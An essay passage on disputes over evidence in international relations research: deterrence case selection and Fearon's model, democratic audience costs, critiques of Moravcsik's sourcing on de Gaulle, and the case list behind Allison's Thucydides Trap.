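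Huth and Russett's rule probably errs in the opposite direction, because it counts a state as deterred even if it made threats it never planned to carry out and then lost interest. In 1984 they admitted that nobody could say definitively whether a challenger had held back mainly because of the defender's threat, but said they were satisfied that this was largely so in every success on their list. Huth later removed some cases after new evidence showed that the supposed attacker had never meant to attack.

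Outsiders could not easily check either side's evidence. Lebow and Stein complained that Huth's book cited only one data collection, seven secondary works, three reference works and five studies of crises, though Huth told them he had used many other sources. For a case involving China, Lebow and Stein withheld the names of their own sources to protect Chinese scholars. Both pairs promised to publish full case summaries in the same edited volume, but in 2002 Fearon was still citing the summaries as unpublished typescripts.

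### Looking only where general deterrence has failed

A year before this exchange, Achen and Snidal (1989) raised a more basic objection to judging deterrence by its crises in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. They criticized scholars, including Lebow and Stein, who had studied crises in detail and concluded that rational deterrence theory did not describe how leaders behave. According to that theory, a state attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving things alone.

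Achen and Snidal replied that a crisis begins when someone makes a challenge, so a collection of crises contains only cases where general deterrence has already failed. This is a form of selecting on the outcome, and they called the resulting tests "so biased as to be useless". They still considered case studies essential for suggesting which causes to look for.

They also noticed how much the answer to how often deterrence succeeds depends on the rule for including a case. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, and the United States sent a large naval force. Russett had counted this as a deterrence success and Alexander George and Richard Smoke as a failure, while Lebow had left it out because the crisis was not acute enough.

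One alternative is to examine all pairs of states, including those that never had a crisis. Many such pairs have no quarrel, which makes deterrence look weaker than it is, but with this method researchers know the direction of the error. Achen and Snidal gave the example of an alliance that appears to cut the chance of war by 10%. If half the pairs in the sample were never hostile, the whole effect must come from the other half, where it is 20%.

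Their objection also limits what Huth and Russett could claim, since all of the 58 cases they studied began with a challenge. But it does not explain why two pairs of scholars studying immediate deterrence got such different results.

### Fearon's argument about who starts a crisis

James Fearon offered an explanation in his 1992 dissertation and developed it in later articles. He thought both pairs had applied a theory about preventing challenges to situations in which a challenge had already happened. His model of a crisis has four moves:

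1. The challenger decides whether to threaten the protégé. If it does not, nothing changes and general deterrence has held.
2. The defender decides whether to answer with a threat, for example by mobilising.
3. The challenger decides whether to act or back off.
4. If the challenger acts, the defender decides whether to fight.

The older theory covers only the third and fourth moves. Cases enter Huth and Russett's data just before the third move, after one state has chosen to threaten and another has chosen to respond. Each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

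Threats convey information in this model because leaders who make a show of force and then retreat may lose standing with voters, a parliament or a politburo. Fearon calls this an audience cost. Without it, a government that would never fight could make the same threats as one that would, so nobody would learn anything from them. Leaders do not always face this cost, and Fearon thought Saddam Hussein's statements in late 1990 were hard to interpret because nobody could tell whether he would face it if he were bluffing.

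A simplified version of the payoffs in Fearon's (1994) *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* shows why expectations determine who starts a crisis. Suppose an opportunistic state wants something worth *a*, but will retreat if it meets resistance and then incur an audience cost of *r*. If it expects resistance with probability *p*, a challenge is worth (1 − *p*)*a* − *pr* to it on average, so it should challenge only if *p* is less than *a*/(*a* + *r*). If the prize and the audience cost are equal, the opportunist won't challenge when it thinks resistance is more likely than not. A state that would rather fight than retreat may challenge even when it is almost sure of resistance.

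In the full model, each government knows how willing it is to fight but can only guess how willing the other is. The challengers least willing to fight never threaten, some of the others threaten but retreat if they meet resistance, and the most willing threaten and carry on. If each government knew the other's willingness in advance, a deterrent threat would fail every time a government made one, because only states already prepared for war would provoke it.

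Fearon concludes that sincere deterrent threats tend to fail and doubtful ones tend to succeed, because challengers consider the defender's likely response before they act. When they expect the defender to fight, only determined states issue a challenge. The defender can see this, so it has little reason to bluff, and any threat it makes is probably sincere. But such a threat tends to fail because the challenger had already allowed for it. When resistance looks unlikely, opportunists issue challenges too. A defender may then bluff in the hope of scaring one off, and often it works.

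A hypothetical set of 200 situations illustrates the size of the effect. The defender is credible in 100 of them, and its credibility is doubtful in the other 100.

| Invented situations | Credible defender | Doubtful defender |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 100 | 100 |
| Challenges | 20 | 100 |
| Deterrent threats in reply | 20 | 50 |
| Threats that succeed | 5 | 40 |
| Success rate of threats | 25% | 80% |
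| Protégé escapes attack or concessions | 85 | 40 |

A credible threat protects the protégé more than twice as often as a doubtful one, mainly by preventing 80 of the 100 challenges. Fearon thought that a more credible threat should also work better in any one crisis, all else equal. But a scholar who sees only the crises would wrongly conclude that credibility is harmful, because credible and doubtful defenders face different kinds of challenger in those crises.

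The same numbers reproduce something like the 1990 dispute. In the table, 45 of the 70 threats (64%) succeed. A coder who discards the doubtful defenders because they did not make proper deterrent threats will report a success rate of 25%. Fearon argued that Lebow and Stein had done essentially this to Huth and Russett's data, so the low success rate Lebow and Stein found was to be expected if leaders behave rationally.

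### The evidence for Fearon's explanation

Fearon compared crises in which the challenger started with different expectations. In July 1914 Austrian leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight, so Serbian mobilisation was entirely believable and made no difference. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought that Russia was about as likely to fight as not. Russian preparations soon convinced him that it would, but he then tried to put the blame for the war on Russia. Germany had least expected Britain to fight. German leaders kept doubting British warnings until Britain declared war. Yet after a fairly clear warning reached Berlin on 29 July, Bethmann twice urged Austria-Hungary to show restraint. Fearon thinks an earlier British threat might have worked even though Germany would have had reason to doubt it.

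He contrasted this with Venezuela in the winter of 1902–03. Germany was using warships to collect debts, and American officials had indicated they would not object as long as Germany took no territory. Then the United States concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Theodore Roosevelt issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration. Historians still dispute whether Roosevelt gave the German ambassador a private ultimatum, and few would say he was clearly ready for war.

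These comparisons support the argument but do not establish it, as Fearon says of the 1914 evidence. Bethmann's estimate of Russia comes from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, and historians have questioned whether Riezler rewrote the July entries later. Marc Trachtenberg thought Bethmann briefly changed course more because of news of Russia's partial mobilisation than because of the British warning. If he is right, the threat that Germany found more credible had the larger effect, which is awkward for Fearon's argument.

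Fearon tested his argument statistically on Huth and Russett's own 58 cases. The argument implies that threats should fail more often when there is any sign, visible before the crisis, that the defender will fight for the protégé. Alliances and geographical closeness both fitted this prediction. Arms supplies also fitted, but unexpectedly, since defenders who supplied the protégé with arms were less likely to fight and their threats were more likely to succeed. Trade did not fit, because more trade went with both fighting and success.

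Three out of four is encouraging, but four coin tosses produce at least three heads 31% of the time. The result for alliances is also not fully independent evidence, because Huth and Russett had already noticed in 1984 that alliances were associated with deterrence failure and had suggested much the same reason. Fearon was therefore partly explaining a known pattern, though he improved on their argument by applying the reason consistently to the other ties as well.

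### How much this settles

Fearon showed that threats could fail in most serious crises even if leaders were perfectly rational. Lebow and Stein had explained the failures psychologically, arguing that leaders with a strong motive to challenge ignore warnings or react angrily to them. Both accounts predict the low success rate that Lebow and Stein found, so evidence about what the challenger expected would be more useful for choosing between them. A government that foresaw resistance and went ahead fits Fearon's account, while one that dismissed clear warnings fits Lebow and Stein's. Germany's attitude to Britain in 1914 is hard to classify because Fearon thinks Germany had good reason to discount the British signals, whereas Lebow had treated this as misjudgement.

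The low success rate may also have a simpler cause, a gap in the evidence. If documents prove serious intentions mainly for states that went on to attack, as in the invented example of the sixty challengers, Lebow and Stein would have found few successes even if challengers had not been sorted at the first move. Fearon's mechanism and this gap could both have lowered the rate, and the ten remaining cases are too few to separate their effects.

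The model also doesn't establish how many of Huth and Russett's 34 successes were real, because somebody still has to judge what would have happened in each case without the threat. Fearon does improve on the question Lebow and Stein usually asked, which was whether the challenger would have attacked. A state that can get what it wants by bullying has no need to attack. In the Turkish case, the useful question is whether Turkey would have conceded a share in defending the Straits if the United States had stayed out.

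Munich shows why "success" and "failure" are poor categories for such bargaining. In September 1938 Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia. The prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade him, but he also received the Sudetenland, the border region he had demanded. Deterrence succeeded if its purpose was to prevent an immediate attack, but failed if it was to protect Czechoslovakia's territory. Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) addressed this kind of problem with a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and a middle category for compromise.

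Later researchers mostly accepted that the earlier moves had to be part of the analysis. In *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) complained that scholars described deterrence as a contest between states that anticipate each other, but tested it with statistical methods that ignored the anticipation. They argued that this distorts the results much as leaving out an important cause does, and they built their statistical test from the same model as their theory. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) repeat the central point that a state that escalates a crisis has already taken account of what it could observe about the defender.

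A list of crises can't show how often deterrence works overall, because it leaves out the challenges that deterrence prevented. Huth and Russett partly addressed this in 1993 by studying long-running rivals over time, counting quiet years as well as crises. Their approach still requires a judgement about which states would have attacked if they had not been deterred.

### Whether democracies make more credible threats

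Fearon's idea of audience costs led to another large body of research with a similar weakness. If backing down hurts leaders, it should usually hurt elected leaders more, because voters can remove them. Other governments should then take threats from democracies more seriously. Several statistical studies in the 1990s and 2000s seemed to confirm this.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser examined the data behind the studies. Most of the studies had used one of two standard datasets, a list of militarised disputes and a list of international crises. Testing the theory requires cases in which a government demands something and threatens force if it does not get it. Barely 10% of the cases in one dataset and under 17% in the other met that requirement. Many militarised disputes are incidents such as border clashes or the seizure of fishing boats,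 in which nobody tried to coerce anyone with a threat.

The usual measure of success was also poor. Studies of the disputes often treated a threat as effective if the target did not respond with military action, but a target can refuse a demand without taking military action, or mobilise first and give in later.

Downes and Sechser then used Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and checked whether each target had complied. They found that democracies were no more successful than other states. The earlier finding had depended on cases that contained no relevant threat and on a measure that did not record compliance.

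Their cases are much better suited to the theory, but Fearon's argument applies to them too. If governments believe democratic threats, the more timid governments may give way before they are threatened, leaving democracies to threaten the stubborn ones. Democracies could then have a real advantage even if their threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang tried to allow for this in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015) by modelling the decision to threaten together with the target's response. They found that democratic leaders faced higher audience costs and that targets were more likely to yield when those costs were high. The estimate depends on their model of how leaders decide whether to make a threat, because threats that leaders considered but never made are missing from Sechser's list as well.

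## De Gaulle's European policy and the checking of footnotes

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that Charles de Gaulle, who led France from 1958 to 1969, was more concerned with selling French farm produce than with grand strategy in his policy towards the European Economic Community (EEC). Several critics then compared what Moravcsik had written with the documents he cited. In the deterrence dispute, by contrast, the two sides argued over case summaries that most readers could not see.

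The EEC, or Common Market, had six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In the 1957 Treaty of Rome they agreed to remove tariffs among themselves and charge a common tariff on imports from elsewhere. De Gaulle disliked organisations that could overrule governments, but he kept France in the EEC when he returned to power. He later pressed the other members to set up the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), a system of shared farm subsidies and protection. He also proposed the Fouchet Plan for political cooperation among the six governments, and he vetoed British membership in 1963 and 1967. In 1965 he began a boycott of EEC meetings, the "empty chair" crisis, which lasted about seven months.

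### Grain and grandeur

Most historians attributed these decisions to de Gaulle's geopolitical vision of a Europe led by France and independent of the United States. Moravcsik argued in a 1998 book and a two-part article in 2000 that this vision had played only a "secondary, largely insignificant, role".

Moravcsik (2012), in *Charles de Gaulle and Europe*, explains the economic logic. France needed a market for its subsidised farm goods, and West Germany imported large amounts of food from the United States and other cheap producers. A common tariff and shared subsidies would let French wheat replace American wheat in Germany, with the other members paying part of the cost. Britain also relied on cheap food from overseas, so it would have had good reason to obstruct the scheme as a member.

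De Gaulle was an attractive case for this theory because he seemed unlikely to fit it. If farmers could steer him, they could probably steer any leader. The book's findings about other leaders were more mixed. In *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, Moravcsik (2013) recalls that he had found geopolitics and related ideas important in seven of the fifteen national positions he examined.

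In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Moravcsik preferred primary sources to secondary ones, and "hard" primary sources to "soft" ones. Confidential minutes are hard because officials had little reason to slant them for the public, while speeches, press reports and memoirs are softer. A reviewer in a 1999 symposium accepted the ranking but doubted that it set Moravcsik apart. Moravcsik had illustrated his use of hard sources by mentioning more than a hundred interviews, and most researchers in the field interview people too. An official recalling events thirty years later may also be no more reliable than one writing a memoir.

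Moravcsik also warned that even a broad sample of secondary works is a weak basis for causal inference. In 2013 he estimated that the literature on European integration contained over twenty thousand works, enough to support nearly any plausible interpretation. He thought Lustick had missed a consequence of his own argument. A fair sample of historians will reproduce the prevailing view, so a scholar who wants to overturn that view has to reinterpret the primary evidence. Moravcsik was trying to do this in 1998, so his case depended on whether he had reported the documents accurately.

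### Rereading his documents

Marc Trachtenberg, the historian who had questioned Fearon's account of July 1914, tested Moravcsik's argument mainly against the evidence Moravcsik had presented. Trachtenberg (2000), in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and Europe*, reasoned that authors have every incentive to choose their best evidence, so a thesis that their own sources don't support probably has serious problems.

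In Moravcsik's account, the French foreign minister asked in 1964 why there was a Franco-American conflict, and de Gaulle replied that both countries were agricultural producers and "it all boils down to that". Alain Peyrefitte, the minister whose notes are the source, recorded a narrower exchange, in which the foreign minister described a quarrel in world trade talks and de Gaulle explained that quarrel.

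Moravcsik also wrote that de Gaulle, meeting the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Champs in June 1962, kept bringing up food imports from the Commonwealth and called them "the most fundamental" issue. Trachtenberg checked the British and French records and found that it was Macmillan who had raised the subject and used the phrase. De Gaulle had wondered whether Britain really preferred Europe to the United States.

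Jeffrey Vanke's criticism was harsher, although Moravcsik had been one of his dissertation supervisors, as Vanke disclosed in a note. In *Reconstructing De Gaulle* (2000), Vanke complained mainly about omissions. De Gaulle told Macmillan in late 1959 that he had accepted the Common Market "because it ties the Germans to us". Vanke himself found this explanation implausible, but the remark was in a published collection of French documents and Moravcsik had not discussed it. Moravcsik had relied on memoirs from 1970 for de Gaulle's thinking in 1958, and his own ranking of sources would class them as soft. The published diplomatic documents from 1958 contain no sign that de Gaulle raised agriculture at the meeting in question.

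| French decision | Moravcsik's reading | Main objection in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the EEC, 1958 | France wanted markets, especially for its farmers | Vanke: de Gaulle spoke then of forcing French industry to modernise |
| Threatening to leave over the CAP | Farm interests came before European unity | Trachtenberg: partly right, but de Gaulle expected West Germany to give way |
| Fouchet Plan, 1960–62 | The plan helped to disguise commercial aims | Vanke: de Gaulle had high hopes for it |
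| Veto of Britain, 1963 | Britain would have undermined the CAP | Both: de Gaulle thought Britain too close to the United States |
| "Empty chair" crisis, 1965–66 | Commercial concerns explain much of its origin and nearly all of its outcome | Trachtenberg: they explain the outcome better than the origin |

Trachtenberg accepted part of Moravcsik's argument. He thought Moravcsik had shown that agriculture mattered a great deal to de Gaulle, which surprised him. Vanke conceded less. He treated farm exports as a way for France to keep pace with West German industry, and so as part of geopolitics. This definition is weak because almost any evidence of economic motives will support the geopolitical view, much as almost any behaviour could support the Elmans' version of neorealism. Moravcsik objects that the definition also makes de Gaulle's special vision irrelevant, since any French leader would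 have pursued the same economic goals.

### The press conference of January 1963

De Gaulle announced his first veto of British membership in the Common Market at a press conference on 14 January 1963. Moravcsik wrote in 2000 that de Gaulle had never explicitly mentioned security or any other non-economic concern. Vanke quoted passages from de Gaulle's answer on Britain that contradict this. De Gaulle said that the six members stood together "with regard to their security" because they faced the same threat and because none of them had a special "political or military accord" with an outside power.

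By 2012 Moravcsik had acknowledged one "passing, vague reference" to the Soviet threat, but still wrote that nothing else in the 1,877-word answer concerned military issues. The remark about military accords shows this is wrong too. But he is right that de Gaulle spent most of the answer on tariffs, food prices and trade. De Gaulle described Britain's willingness to join a genuine common tariff and give up its trading privileges as "the whole question".

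De Gaulle also warned that if Britain joined, an enormous Atlantic community under American control would absorb the European one. Moravcsik's first translation had "the colossal Atlantic area under American dominance". Trachtenberg objected that "area" lost the political sense of *Communauté* and that Moravcsik had left out *direction*, which means something like control. Moravcsik restored both words in 2012 but still thought de Gaulle was worried about American pressure in trade talks.

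Trachtenberg explains the emphasis on economics as tact. Shortly before the press conference, de Gaulle had said privately that Britain would be a "Trojan horse for the Americans". Asked whether he would say so in public, he answered, "Not like that!" Moravcsik replies that economics dominated de Gaulle's private conversations as well, so the geopolitical view requires assuming that he misled even close associates. But de Gaulle made the Trojan horse remark in private, so the private record is less one-sided than Moravcsik says, which weakens an otherwise good argument.

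Trachtenberg's test was that if de Gaulle wanted to keep Britain out whatever it conceded on economics, his main reason was probably political. He and Moravcsik both think no concession would have satisfied de Gaulle, which seems to favour Trachtenberg. But Moravcsik cleverly replies that the CAP was unfinished in 1963, and a British government could have signed anything and then worked against the CAP from inside. De Gaulle could therefore have had an economic reason to refuse every British offer. Moravcsik adds that de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, accepted British entry in 1969 on condition that the members settled the CAP's future financing.

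The second British application is harder for Moravcsik to explain. In June 1967 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told de Gaulle that Britain would follow the EEC's existing decisions, including those on agriculture. According to Vanke, de Gaulle then dropped farming and kept returning to Britain's ties with the United States. Wilson's promise was no more binding than Macmillan's would have been, but if de Gaulle mainly doubted British promises about wheat, it is odd that he spent the rest of the meeting on something else.

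### An audit of 221 references

Trachtenberg and Vanke had picked out passages they thought important, so nobody could tell from their articles how common such errors were. In 2004 Robert Lieshout, Mathieu Segers and Anna van der Vleuten published an audit in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, subtitled "soft sources, weak evidence". They compared the sources cited in the book's account of de Gaulle with the claims those sources were supposed to support, and judged 127 of 221 references (57%) inaccurate.

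The audit's figures are best known through Hooghe and Marks (2019), two political scientists who defend a rival theory. *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* argues that national identity and mass politics limit European integration. It accepts the audit's verdict on Moravcsik and gives the results in its online appendix. Some of the 127 references led to a "totally different subject", such as another set of negotiations. Others led to the right subject, but Moravcsik had taken the statements out of context or reported their content inaccurately. The auditors concluded that bias had irreparably damaged his account of all four episodes in which he put farming ahead of geopolitics.

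Hooghe and Marks have an interest in the result, but Lieshout is harder to dismiss as a partisan, since he had called the book "convincing" in 2003. Their summary does not break the 127 down by kind of error, which matters. A note that points to the wrong negotiation may be a slip, and the right document may be a few pages away. If the right document does not match the text, the author has lost that piece of evidence.

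Moravcsik came closest to answering in a footnote to his 2013 article, where he refers to criticisms of "clerical errors" in the book. He planned to post the source material for every citation in a twenty-page section on de Gaulle, and said he was preparing a further response for the same journal. Hooghe and Marks wrote in 2019 that he had still not responded to the audit. "Clerical errors" poorly describes statements taken out of context. It does not fit Trachtenberg's examples either, because attributing Macmillan's words to de Gaulle changes the meaning of the evidence.

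One way to distinguish carelessness from bias would be to correct every error and see whether the corrections strengthen or weaken Moravcsik's thesis. Random errors should sometimes have hurt it. But most notes in any book support its argument. If 90% of a book's references support its thesis and the author makes mistakes at random, about 90% of the faulty references will also support it. The total of 127 therefore shows that the notes were unreliable, but the charge of bias depends on how individual errors changed the meaning.

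The dispute over the Fouchet Plan shows how much could depend on one source. Moravcsik had called the plan a "deliberate deception", largely because of a memorandum that Peyrefitte wrote in 1960. According to the appendix, the auditors objected that he had taken it from a secondary source and exaggerated Peyrefitte's importance. Vanke had already dismissed it as the personal reflections of a man who did not join the government until more than a year later. Moravcsik replied to his critics in 2000 that de Gaulle had read the memorandum, used similar language, acted accordingly and soon promoted its author. The promotion shows that de Gaulle thought well of Peyrefitte, but it does not show that he adopted the plan in the memorandum. By 2012 Moravcsik had moderated his view slightly and accepted that de Gaulle also had sincere geopolitical motives.

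### Whether the thesis is true anyway

A thesis can be right even if its author cites sources badly, but bad citations don't prove it. To judge Moravcsik's thesis about de Gaulle, it helps to look for evidence that does not depend on his footnotes.

Moravcsik claimed in 2012 that most scholars of de Gaulle's European policy now agreed with him. His best example is N. Piers Ludlow, a historian who has worked in several countries' archives. In 1997 Ludlow argued that the veto had little to do with trade or farming, but he later gave much more weight to economic interests. He found that France acted cautiously during the "empty chair" crisis. It withdrew its permanent representative but left his deputy in place, and it blocked the EEC budget for 1966 only after checking that an emergency procedure existed. A government that cared mainly about sovereignty might have done more damage.

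This is real support, and it does not depend on the 221 references. But Ludlow also thought that Moravcsik had overstated how far the CAP defined French policy and had explained too much by one cause. Moravcsik complains in his article that most scholars of de Gaulle's foreign policy as a whole still hold the geopolitical view. Whether there is a consensus therefore depends on who counts as a specialist. Historians of the EEC work mostly with files about tariffs and wheat, and historians of the Western alliance with files about missiles, so each group may overestimate how much its own files explain de Gaulle's policy.

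Moravcsik also described Trachtenberg as having moved closer to his view. He quoted Trachtenberg's remark from 2000 that people judge such theories more by plausibility than by evidence, and presented it as an admission that the documents favoured the economic view. In the original, Trachtenberg was describing how people, including himself, form their first assumptions. He went on to say that one cannot always stop there, and he had already spent most of the article arguing from documents.

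Critics who check the sources still have to use judgement. De Gaulle repeatedly threatened to leave the EEC if he did not get the CAP. Trachtenberg conceded that these threats gave Moravcsik's thesis some support, because they suggest that de Gaulle was willing to risk European unity for farmers. In their appendix, Hooghe and Marks argue the opposite: France would also have lost the CAP by leaving, so the threats show that geopolitics came first. Trachtenberg's inference is more natural, since people do not usually threaten to leave over something they consider secondary.

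In 2018 Moravcsik wrote that few scholars still contested his theory's ability to explain the past, and Hooghe and Marks quoted this claim to dispute it. The evidence on both sides supports a more modest version of his theory. Farm exports were a major reason for French policy and probably the main reason for the CAP. The claim that geopolitics was "largely insignificant" has much weaker support, especially for the two vetoes.

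### Moravcsik checks Rosato

Moravcsik brought similar charges against Sebastian Rosato, whose *Europe United* (2011) argued that France and Germany had built the EEC to balance against the Soviet Union and each other. In his 2013 article, Moravcsik cited Lustick and accused Rosato of selecting historians who agreed with him when the consensus was against him. Rosato had not mentioned Alan Milward's *The Reconstruction of Western Europe*, which Moravcsik considered the most important book on the coal and steel community that preceded the EEC.

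As a rough measure of bias, Moravcsik calculated that Rosato had given 84% of the evidence in his EEC chapter to geopolitics and 16% to other explanations. The corresponding chapter of Moravcsik's own book gave 56% to economics and 44% to geopolitics. But equal space is not always fair, because an explanation with much better evidence should get much more space.

Moravcsik's examples of misquotation are more damaging. Rosato wanted to show that the important decisions about Europe came before 1960, and quoted the legal scholar Joseph Weiler on an "early period" that mattered more than everything since, but Weiler was writing about court rulings that began in 1963. Rosato also cited a German document to show that big business had opposed a customs union like the EEC, although the document reported that the employers' association supported one. Moravcsik traced this second error partly to a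 misunderstood term. In the 1950s, "partial" integration meant schemes for single industries, such as coal, but Rosato took it to mean a union of only a few countries.

Moravcsik checked several dozen citations and judged that nearly half seriously misrepresented their sources. He says he chose citations that looked suspicious and were central to the argument, so his figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole book. If a book has 600 citations and a critic finds 20 bad ones among the 40 that look worst, the overall error rate could be as low as 3%. The auditors' 57% is more informative because it describes the whole set of references they examined, though it applies only to de Gaulle, not to the book's chapters on later treaties.

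Rosato defended his book in the same issue of *Security Studies*. Moravcsik had written that he knew of no earlier work in the field, his own included, that critics had accused of repeatedly reversing the plain meaning of its sources. That may be literally true, but it leaves out how serious the charges against his own book were.

### Linking notes to documents

A rule requiring exact page references makes such checks possible, but a reader still has to find the document. Moravcsik's *Active Citation* (2010) proposed linking notes to an appendix that contains the supporting passages, usually fifty to a hundred words or more each. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University adopted the idea, and *A Guide to Active Citation* (Moravcsik, Elman and Kapiszewski 2013) gave instructions for its first pilot projects. Colin Elman, the guide's second author, had answered Schroeder in 1995.

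The repository later developed a successor, annotation for transparent inquiry. Authors attach their notes to the online version of an article, so readers can open them beside the text. A note can include an excerpt from the source, a link to it and an explanation of how it supports the claim.

Active citation would probably have prevented several of the errors in this dispute. An author who had to paste in the 1964 exchange about trade talks could hardly have presented it as a statement about Franco-American relations in general. A hundred-word excerpt would have helped much less with the press conference, where the argument is over how to read an answer of almost two thousand words. Active citation also cannot show what an author left out, such as de Gaulle's remark to Macmillan about tying down the Germans, so it does little to address source selection.

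Uptake appears to be small. The repository's public page on Hypothesis, a tool for annotating websites, lists 2,262 annotations. That is only about ten times the number of references that Lieshout and his colleagues checked in one part of one book, although Moravcsik reported in 2010 that about 70% of scholars in the field rely mainly on qualitative methods. Annotating adds work for authors and mainly makes it easier for critics to find their mistakes.

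One of the annotated projects is Timothy Crawford's study of the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, in the July crisis of 1914. Its notes fully cite telegrams in the published British documents, so a reader can check Crawford's claims against them in minutes. G. P. Gooch and Harold Temperley edited that collection, and Temperley wrote that they could not tell the whole truth.

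## The sixteen cases of the Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, who wrote the 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, made one of the best-known historical claims in foreign policy. In a 2015 article, which Harvard's Belfer Center reproduces, he reported that twelve of sixteen contests between a rising and a ruling power over five hundred years had ended in war. He has published the list of cases, which is short enough to check. His book *Destined for War* (2017) used the pattern to warn about China and the United States.

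Allison named the danger after Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In the translation Allison uses, the rise of Athens and Sparta's fear of it "made war inevitable". Richard Ned Lebow, one of the scholars in the deterrence dispute, and the classicist Daniel Tompkins object in Washington Monthly (2016) that the Greek verb means only that Sparta was under pressure to fight. They add that Athens had been powerful for fifty years and that Persia was the dominant state in the region. The historian Arthur Waldron writes in *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017) that two leading classicists, Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, had long ago shown that the text contains no such trap. These objections concern the trap's name and don't change Allison's count, because the ancient war is not one of his sixteen cases.

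### Allison's rule and his list

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page, Allison's team looked for every instance since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power, either in a region or in a field such as control of the seas. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. It took candidate cases from general histories and political science surveys, then compared them with leading accounts of each case. Where historians disagreed, it used *The New Cambridge Modern History* as a "referee".

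Naming a referee is a real answer to Lustick's worry, because it makes it harder to pick a congenial historian for each case. But the main volumes of that history appeared between 1957 and 1970 and stop at 1945, so they cannot settle anything about the last two cases. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* contains these entries:

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
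| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Wars, 1519–59 |
| 16th–17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Wars between 1526 and 1699 |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Part of the Thirty Years' War, 1630–48 |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Wars, 1652–74 |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | Four wars between 1689 and 1763 |
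| Around 1800 | Britain | France | Wars, 1792–1815 |
| Mid-19th century | France, Britain | Russia | Crimean War, 1853–56 |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 |
| Around 1900 | China, Russia | Japan | Wars, 1894–95 and 1904–05 |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War |
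| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, Britain | Germany | Second World War |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| Since the 1990s | Britain, France | Germany | No war |

The sixteen cases are not independent. Germany is the rising power in four of them, and the Habsburgs are the rising power against France in the same decades that they are the ruling power against the Ottomans. The team also had to decide what counts as a single case. It treats Japan's wars with China and Russia as one case but splits the Second World War into two.

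On the methodology page, the team argues that selection bias does not arise, because they tried to include "the entire universe of cases" instead of a sample. This defence requires a complete list, but the team asks readers to suggest additions. It also requires a rule that two researchers could apply with the same result. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, points out that Allison does not say how to measure a rise, how fast a "rapid" shift must be or what counts as a threat to displace a ruling power. The team acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

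### Four disputed entries

Lebow and Tompkins call the entry on Japan and the United States "ludicrous", because Japan's economy in 1941 was one eleventh the size of America's. They think Japan attacked because of American embargoes on oil and scrap metal and because it hoped to act freely in the Pacific. The case file treats Japan as a challenger to the American-led order in Asia, which is more defensible, since Japan had a powerful Pacific fleet. (The entry lists the contested domain as land and sea power "in Europe", presumably a copying mistake.) But the file's narrative also describes the oil embargo as the final straw. American fear of being displaced explains little of this war, even if Japan was a rising power in the region.

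The dispute over the First World War is about which pair of countries mattered. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by Steve Chan that criticises Allison. One of the reviewers, Jack Levy, argues that Allison was wrong to present 1914 as an Anglo-German struggle, because the naval race between the two countries was largely over by 1911 or 1912 and Germany mainly feared Russia. The case file describes a second trap between Germany and a rising Russia, though Levy thinks the matching pages in Allison's book read like a late addition.

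The version with Russia as the rising power fits the evidence better, but it makes Germany the threatened power instead of the rising one. The case counts as a war either way. This flexibility makes the theory too easy to confirm, because the five European great powers form ten pairs, and in six of them the two countries fought on opposite sides in the war that began in 1914. It would be surprising if none of those six pairs included a country that was gaining on the other.

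The entry on Portugal and Spain leaves out a war that would support Allison's thesis. Portugal fought Castile, the larger part of the future Spain, from 1475 to 1479. According to a note in the case file, this war does not count because Portugal was trying to acquire Castile by inheritance, not to stop its rise. Yet the entry on France and Britain counts the wars of the Spanish and Austrian successions, which also began as disputes over inheritance. Excluding those wars would not change Allison's total, because the entry also includes the Seven Years' War. Counting the Portuguese war would raise the total by one.

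Hanania questions whether Germany's peaceful rise since the 1990s belongs on the list, since Germany, Britain and France were NATO allies and EU members. He asks why, if that case is included, the American takeover of France's role in Southeast Asia is not. According to the case file itself, American protection probably influenced Germany's decision not to build up its army, so it is odd to call Britain and France the ruling powers.

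### Rivalries that are missing

When Hanania wrote, the project's website listed fourteen more cases for possible inclusion, seven of which had ended in war. Adding them all would make the total 19 wars in 30 cases. Hanania says the definitions are too vague to decide whether these cases belong, not that Allison should have added them.

Hanania also mentions that China's economy has overtaken Japan's and Russia's without a war. Allison's team could easily miss such cases because it searched histories for "competition" between rising and ruling powers. One of its main sources, Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*, is largely a catalogue of wars. Hanania compares this way of choosing cases to picking the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how many end up fighting, and using the figure to predict a fight between any two strong men.

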